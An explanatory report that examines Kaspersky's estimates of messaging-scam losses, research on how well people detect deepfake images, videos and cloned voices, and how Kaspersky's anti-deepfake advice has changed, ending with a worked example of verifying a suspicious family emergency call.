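Kaspersky wrote that losses "could exceed" this sum if 10% of users were affected. That percentage can't be estimated from the survey, because everyone in it was a victim. Kaspersky also did not say over what period the losses would occur. Each percentage point in the assumed rate changes the estimate by about $22 billion, so 2% would give $44 billion and 20% would give $440 billion.

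The $733 average loss is also uncertain when applied to the whole world. The survey included nobody from Asia or Latin America, where a large share of messaging users live. Only 51% of the victims had lost money, while others had given away personal data. It is unclear from the published results whether the average includes people who lost nothing. If it doesn't, the average across all victims would be about $374, and the total would fall to $112 billion even at the same 10% rate.

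Kaspersky's March 2026 survey questioned general internet users in 18 countries rather than victims. In the past year, 56% of respondents had faced online fraud, including those who recognised the scam and ignored it. Kaspersky also reported that 45% had become victims of attacks, but this figure includes hacked accounts, leaked data and malware. Neither percentage can replace the assumed 10%, and only four countries (France, Germany, Italy and Spain) took part in both surveys.

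A closer match comes from the London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG), which sells risk and fraud-prevention services. For its *Global Fraud Report 2026* (2026), LSEG surveyed more than 21,000 adults in 14 markets online in late 2025. One in ten had lost money to scams within two years, and one in five said they had encountered AI-enabled scams. Kaspersky's 10% is therefore not an absurd guess. But LSEG's figure covers all scams over two years, so the share of people who lose money to messaging scams in a single year should be lower, and the share who lose it to scams that use AI lower still.

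## Can people recognise a deepfake, and does Kaspersky's advice help?

Most people are only somewhat better than chance at recognising recent deepfakes, and a careful reading of Kaspersky's test of employees supports this. Since 2023 the company has published lists of flaws to look and listen for. Its newer advice is mainly to hang up and call back, which doesn't require noticing a flaw.

### How many people know what a deepfake is

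In August 2024 the Dominican news site Diario Digital reported Kaspersky's figure that 69% of users in Latin America did not know what a deepfake was. The OECD's *AI deepfakes and voice cloning fuel cyberfraud and espionage*, a machine-written summary of news coverage, gives a figure of 75% for Peru. Neither source gives the survey's date, sample size or question wording.

The wording could make a large difference, because someone who has seen a fake Elon Musk promoting cryptocurrency may know that such videos exist without knowing the English word for them. The figures are at least believable, since only about 36% of the UK residents recruited for *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (Lewis, Vu and colleagues, 2023) already knew of deepfakes.

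### The employee test

In 2023 Kaspersky surveyed 2,000 employees of small and large companies in the Middle East, Türkiye and Africa. According to the footnotes to Kaspersky's *Only 21% of employees in South Africa could tell a deepfake* (2024), the company first asked people whether they could distinguish a deepfake from a real image. It then showed them two images from videos of a popular American actor, one of them from a deepfake, and asked which was fake.

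Kaspersky (2024) later published results for the whole region. Eye of Riyadh's *Only 20% of employees in the kingdom of Saudi Arabia could tell* (2024) gives the Saudi figures, and Marketing Türkiye's *Deepfake’i ayırt edebileceğini düşünen çalışanların yarısı yanılıyor* gives the Turkish ones. Datatechvibe's *Evaluating the Risks of Deepfakes in UAE Organisations* gives only the share of employees in the United Arab Emirates who said they could recognise a deepfake.

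| Place | Said they could tell | Reported as passing | Passing as a share of claiming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole region | 51% | 25% | 49% |
| South Africa | 42% | 21% | 50% |
| Saudi Arabia | 41% | 20% | 49% |
| Türkiye | 43% | 21% | 49% |
| United Arab Emirates | 37% | Not given | – |

The pass rates are hard to believe if taken at face value. Someone who picks one of two images at random has a 50% chance of being right. If 2,000 people guessed this way, between about 48% and 52% of them would be right in 19 surveys out of 20. A true pass rate of 25% would mean that three-quarters of the employees mistook the fake for the real image.

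Kaspersky's Dmitry Anikin described the result differently. He said many employees claimed they could spot a deepfake, but "only half of them could actually do it". According to the Turkish headline, too, half of those who think they can tell are wrong. Wherever both figures exist, the pass rate is almost exactly half the share who claimed the skill. Kaspersky's 21% therefore most likely counts only people who both claimed the skill and chose correctly.

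This is an inference, since Kaspersky has not published the full results. If it is right, 42 of every 100 South African employees said they could tell a deepfake, and half of them, 21, picked the right image. The answers of the other 58 are missing. If those 58 had guessed, another 29 would have been right, and the overall pass rate would have been 50%. The headline would then be wrong, but the employees who said they could tell a deepfake would still have done no better than chance.

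An alternative explanation is that the fake looked more real than the genuine image. People can score well below the guessing rate. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) reports 23% accuracy on deepfakes of familiar people, which would include a film star. The researchers attribute this partly to a bias towards accepting recognisable faces as authentic. That bias lowers scores when viewers judge videos one at a time, but not when they must choose which of two images is fake. A misleading pair of images also would not explain why the pass rate stays at half the share of people who claimed they could spot a deepfake.

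One pair of images is a weak test, because an employee could choose correctly by luck and another pair might have been much easier. Still images also can't show several of the flaws that the same press release told readers to watch for, such as jerky movement and odd blinking.

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency got a similar-looking result from 1,050 people in October 2024. Nearly 80% were confident they could identify deepfakes, but only a quarter could tell them from legitimate videos, according to Singapore Law Watch's *3 out of 4 in Singapore cannot identify deepfake content*. Here too, the score means little unless we know the test's format, because someone guessing on two separate videos has a 25% chance of getting both right.

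Lewis and colleagues provide better evidence that people's confidence is a poor guide to whether they can spot a deepfake. They warned 365 people that at least one of five videos of Tom Cruise was a deepfake. Only 21.6% picked the fake and nothing else, compared with the 20% expected from choosing one video at random. Nearly half picked more than one video. People's confidence in their ability was unrelated to whether they succeeded.

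### How Kaspersky's advice has changed

Some of Kaspersky's advice depends on noticing a flaw in the fake, while the rest consists of checks that would work even if the fake were perfect.

| Version | Flaws to notice | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, on voices | Monotone or unintelligible speech, poor sound, strange noises | Stop the call and double-check through several channels |
| January 2024, on video | Jerky movement, shifts in light or skin tone, strange or no blinking, poor lip movement, low picture quality | "Trust but verify", with no method given |
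| April 2024, on both | Most of the flaws above | Ask something only that person might know, or stop the call and check through several channels |
| July 2026, on both | None listed | End the conversation, contact the person another way, keep evidence, report the fake |
| Current guide, on voices | None in the voice itself | Hang up, call a saved number, agree on a family codeword |

Kaspersky's advice has included checking through another channel from the start, but the newest versions no longer include the list of flaws. Kaspersky now warns that a familiar voice no longer proves a call is genuine, and the warning signs in its guide concern the request: urgency, secrecy, an unknown number, or payment by gift card or cryptocurrency. According to bangkokbiznews, the July 2026 advice adds that replying to a scammer confirms that somebody uses the number or account and invites more pressure.

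The versions conflict on one point. In April 2024 Kaspersky suggested testing the caller with a private question, but its current guide advises against staying on the line for follow-up questions, because scammers use the conversation to adapt their story. The newer advice is safer because criminals, as Kaspersky has described, use AI tools to gather personal facts about their targets. A correct answer is therefore weaker evidence of the caller's identity than it used to be.

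### Looking for flaws

The best evidence for teaching people to look for flaws is *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026). The researchers catalogued the visible flaws in 500 fake faces from five image generators and used the catalogue to build training materials. In an experiment with 524 people, training improved accuracy for most of the generators. The researchers found no significant decline among the 342 people retested five months later.

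But the flaws varied widely between generators. Hair merged into the skin of the face in more than half of the sampled images from StyleGAN3, a 2021 generator, but in at most a fifth of those from GPT-5. Malformed teeth were fairly common in StyleGAN3's faces and absent from GPT-5's. Training people on a specific generator's flaws usually helped more than general training, but someone looking at a suspicious picture seldom knows which generator made it. The faces were also still images, which viewers could examine in a way that a live call doesn't allow.

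Movement does seem to help people tell real faces from fake ones. In *Is this real?*, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that 2,203 students judging still faces did no better than chance, while participants in a second study correctly judged 63% of a mix of real and face-swapped videos. They recognised 75% of the real videos but only half of the fakes, which came from an older collection.

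Newer deepfake videos are harder to spot. In *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), viewers watched muted five-second clips of people speaking, some of them made entirely by recent video generators. They caught 52.6% of the fakes, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% for two other collections of deepfakes. The paper's full title includes the phrase "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", which goes too far. Viewers called only about 24% of the real clips fake, whereas guessing would have produced similar rates for real and fake clips. The clips had no sound, so viewers couldn't check whether the lips matched the words.

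How sure people feel is no better a guide to whether they are right about a video than it was with Kaspersky's pair of images. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), 195 people correctly identified 72% of the deepfake videos and 79% of the real ones but felt equally sure about both, so feeling unsure is not a useful warning that a video has fooled them.

A checklist of details may not match how people recognise fakes. According to *Can deepfakes be used to study emotion perception?*, viewers do worse when a face is upside down, misaligned or partly hidden, which suggests that they rely on the face as a whole. Guo and colleagues found that people can learn to use details in still pictures, but somebody talking to an apparent colleague on video would probably struggle to do the same.

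Fraudsters can also hide the signs of a deepfake. Kaspersky's lead data scientist, Vladislav Tushkanov, listed signs such as poorly rendered hair, errors in clothing and trouble when a hand passes over the face, but warned that an adversary may lower the video quality to conceal them, Zawya reported. Kaspersky's January 2024 list therefore treats deliberately poor quality as a sign too. But a weak connection produces much the same picture, so anyone who relied on this sign would suspect a lot of genuine callers.

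Kaspersky's July 2026 advice also recommended online detection tools, including Deepware, Sensity AI and Hive Moderation. Shykula and colleagues tested nine research detectors on their videos, using a scale where 50 is random and 100 is perfect. The detectors scored between 44 and 70, down from 76 to 94 on an earlier set of deepfakes. The products Kaspersky named may do better, but a clean result does not prove that a video is real.

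### Listening for flaws

The evidence against relying on flaws to spot deepfakes is strongest for voices. For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 people from just two recordings of each. In one experiment, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and decided whether both were of the same person. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, they answered "same person" about 80% of the time. They rarely gave that answer for two different people with similar voices, so the clones had captured something particular to each speaker.

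In the other experiment, 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. This is better than guessing, but they still mistook about four in ten clones for real voices and about a third of the real voices for clones.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found even less difference. In their main comparison, 50 listeners labelled 58% of clones and 62% of real voices as human, a gap that could be due to chance. The researchers had removed breaths and background noise from all the clips, which took away some possible clues. Listeners did much better with artificial voices that didn't imitate a specific person, labelling only 41% of them as human. The voice in an automated bank call may therefore be easier to recognise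 as artificial than a cloned relative's voice, although real banks use artificial voices too.

Some of the signs Kaspersky tells people to listen for may mislead them. It told people to be alert to strange noises, but Barrington and colleagues found that background noise didn't help listeners, and they recommend ignoring it. The six recordings that all of their listeners classified correctly were real, and they contained background noise, mouth clicks and hesitations such as "um". In those cases, clean speech would have been more suspicious. Speaking pace and accent seemed more useful, though this is based on what the better listeners said they had paid attention to.

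*Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether brief training helps people recognise AI speech. Thirty people listened to about 12 minutes of speech labelled "human" or "AI". Afterwards, their brain responses to the two kinds of speech differed, but their ability to tell them apart had not improved significantly. They became more likely to answer "AI", even when the speaker was human. Such a small experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but it gives reason to doubt that a short course of the kind Kaspersky sells would teach employees to recognise a cloned voice.

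Most of these experiments also make people look better at spotting deepfakes than they would otherwise be, because the participants knew that some of the material might be fake. Lewis and colleagues showed other participants the Tom Cruise videos without warning and then asked whether they had noticed anything out of the ordinary. Of those whose set included the deepfake, 32.9% said yes, compared with 34.1% of those who had seen only real videos.

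### An urgent call from a relative

Suppose a man's phone rings late in the evening and he hears his daughter crying. She says she has hit a pedestrian and needs money for a lawyer at once, and she begs him not to tell her mother.

If he listens for flaws, almost everything he might notice has an innocent explanation. He would expect a bad line and traffic noise on a call from the roadside, and a frightened person may be hard to understand. Monotone speech would be odd, but he would have little chance to hear it in a few seconds of sobbing.

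Lewis and colleagues set out a formula for how much such a judgement is worth. Let π be the probability that the call is fake before he listens, d_F the share of fakes that listeners recognise and d_T the share of real voices that they recognise. If the voice sounds fake to him, then:

P(fake | sounds fake) = d_F × π ÷ [d_F × π + (1 − d_T) × (1 − π)]

Barrington and colleagues' figures give d_F = 0.608 and d_T = 0.674. If he starts from an even chance, a voice that sounds fake raises the probability of fraud to 65%, while a voice that sounds real lowers it only to 37%. Neither result is certain enough to justify sending thousands of dollars or abandoning a daughter who may be in trouble. He knows her voice far better than the listeners in the experiment knew the speakers' voices, which might help him. But he is frightened, and the mother in Arizona remained certain that she had heard her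 own child.

Barrington and colleagues tentatively suggest keeping the caller talking with open-ended questions, because listeners did better with longer, unscripted speech. Kaspersky instead advises hanging up, which is better advice for this call. The benefit of longer, unscripted speech was uncertain even in the laboratory, where the cloned voices were generated from text. A fraudster who converts his own speech live can include natural hesitations, and he can keep frightening the father as long as they talk.

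The father can check the story by hanging up and calling his daughter on the number saved in his phone. If she answers and is safe, he knows the call was a fraud, whether the caller used a clone, an actor or a bad line. He shouldn't call back the number that rang him, or write to an account that may have been hijacked. If she doesn't answer, he still doesn't know, and the fraudster may have prepared him for this by saying that her phone broke in the crash. He then has to try her friends, or look up the number of the police or hospital himself.

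A family codeword could show sooner whether a caller is genuine, but only if the family agreed on it beforehand and kept it secret. A daughter who really has had an accident may panic and forget the word, so a wrong answer should lead to a call back rather than a refusal to help.

Kaspersky cites no trial showing how often people use these checks under pressure. That may be their main weakness, since more than half of the scams in its April 2026 survey of victims were over within half an hour. The case for calling back is instead that an unnecessary call does little harm. If the daughter really was on the line, she only has to wait another minute or two for her father to ring.
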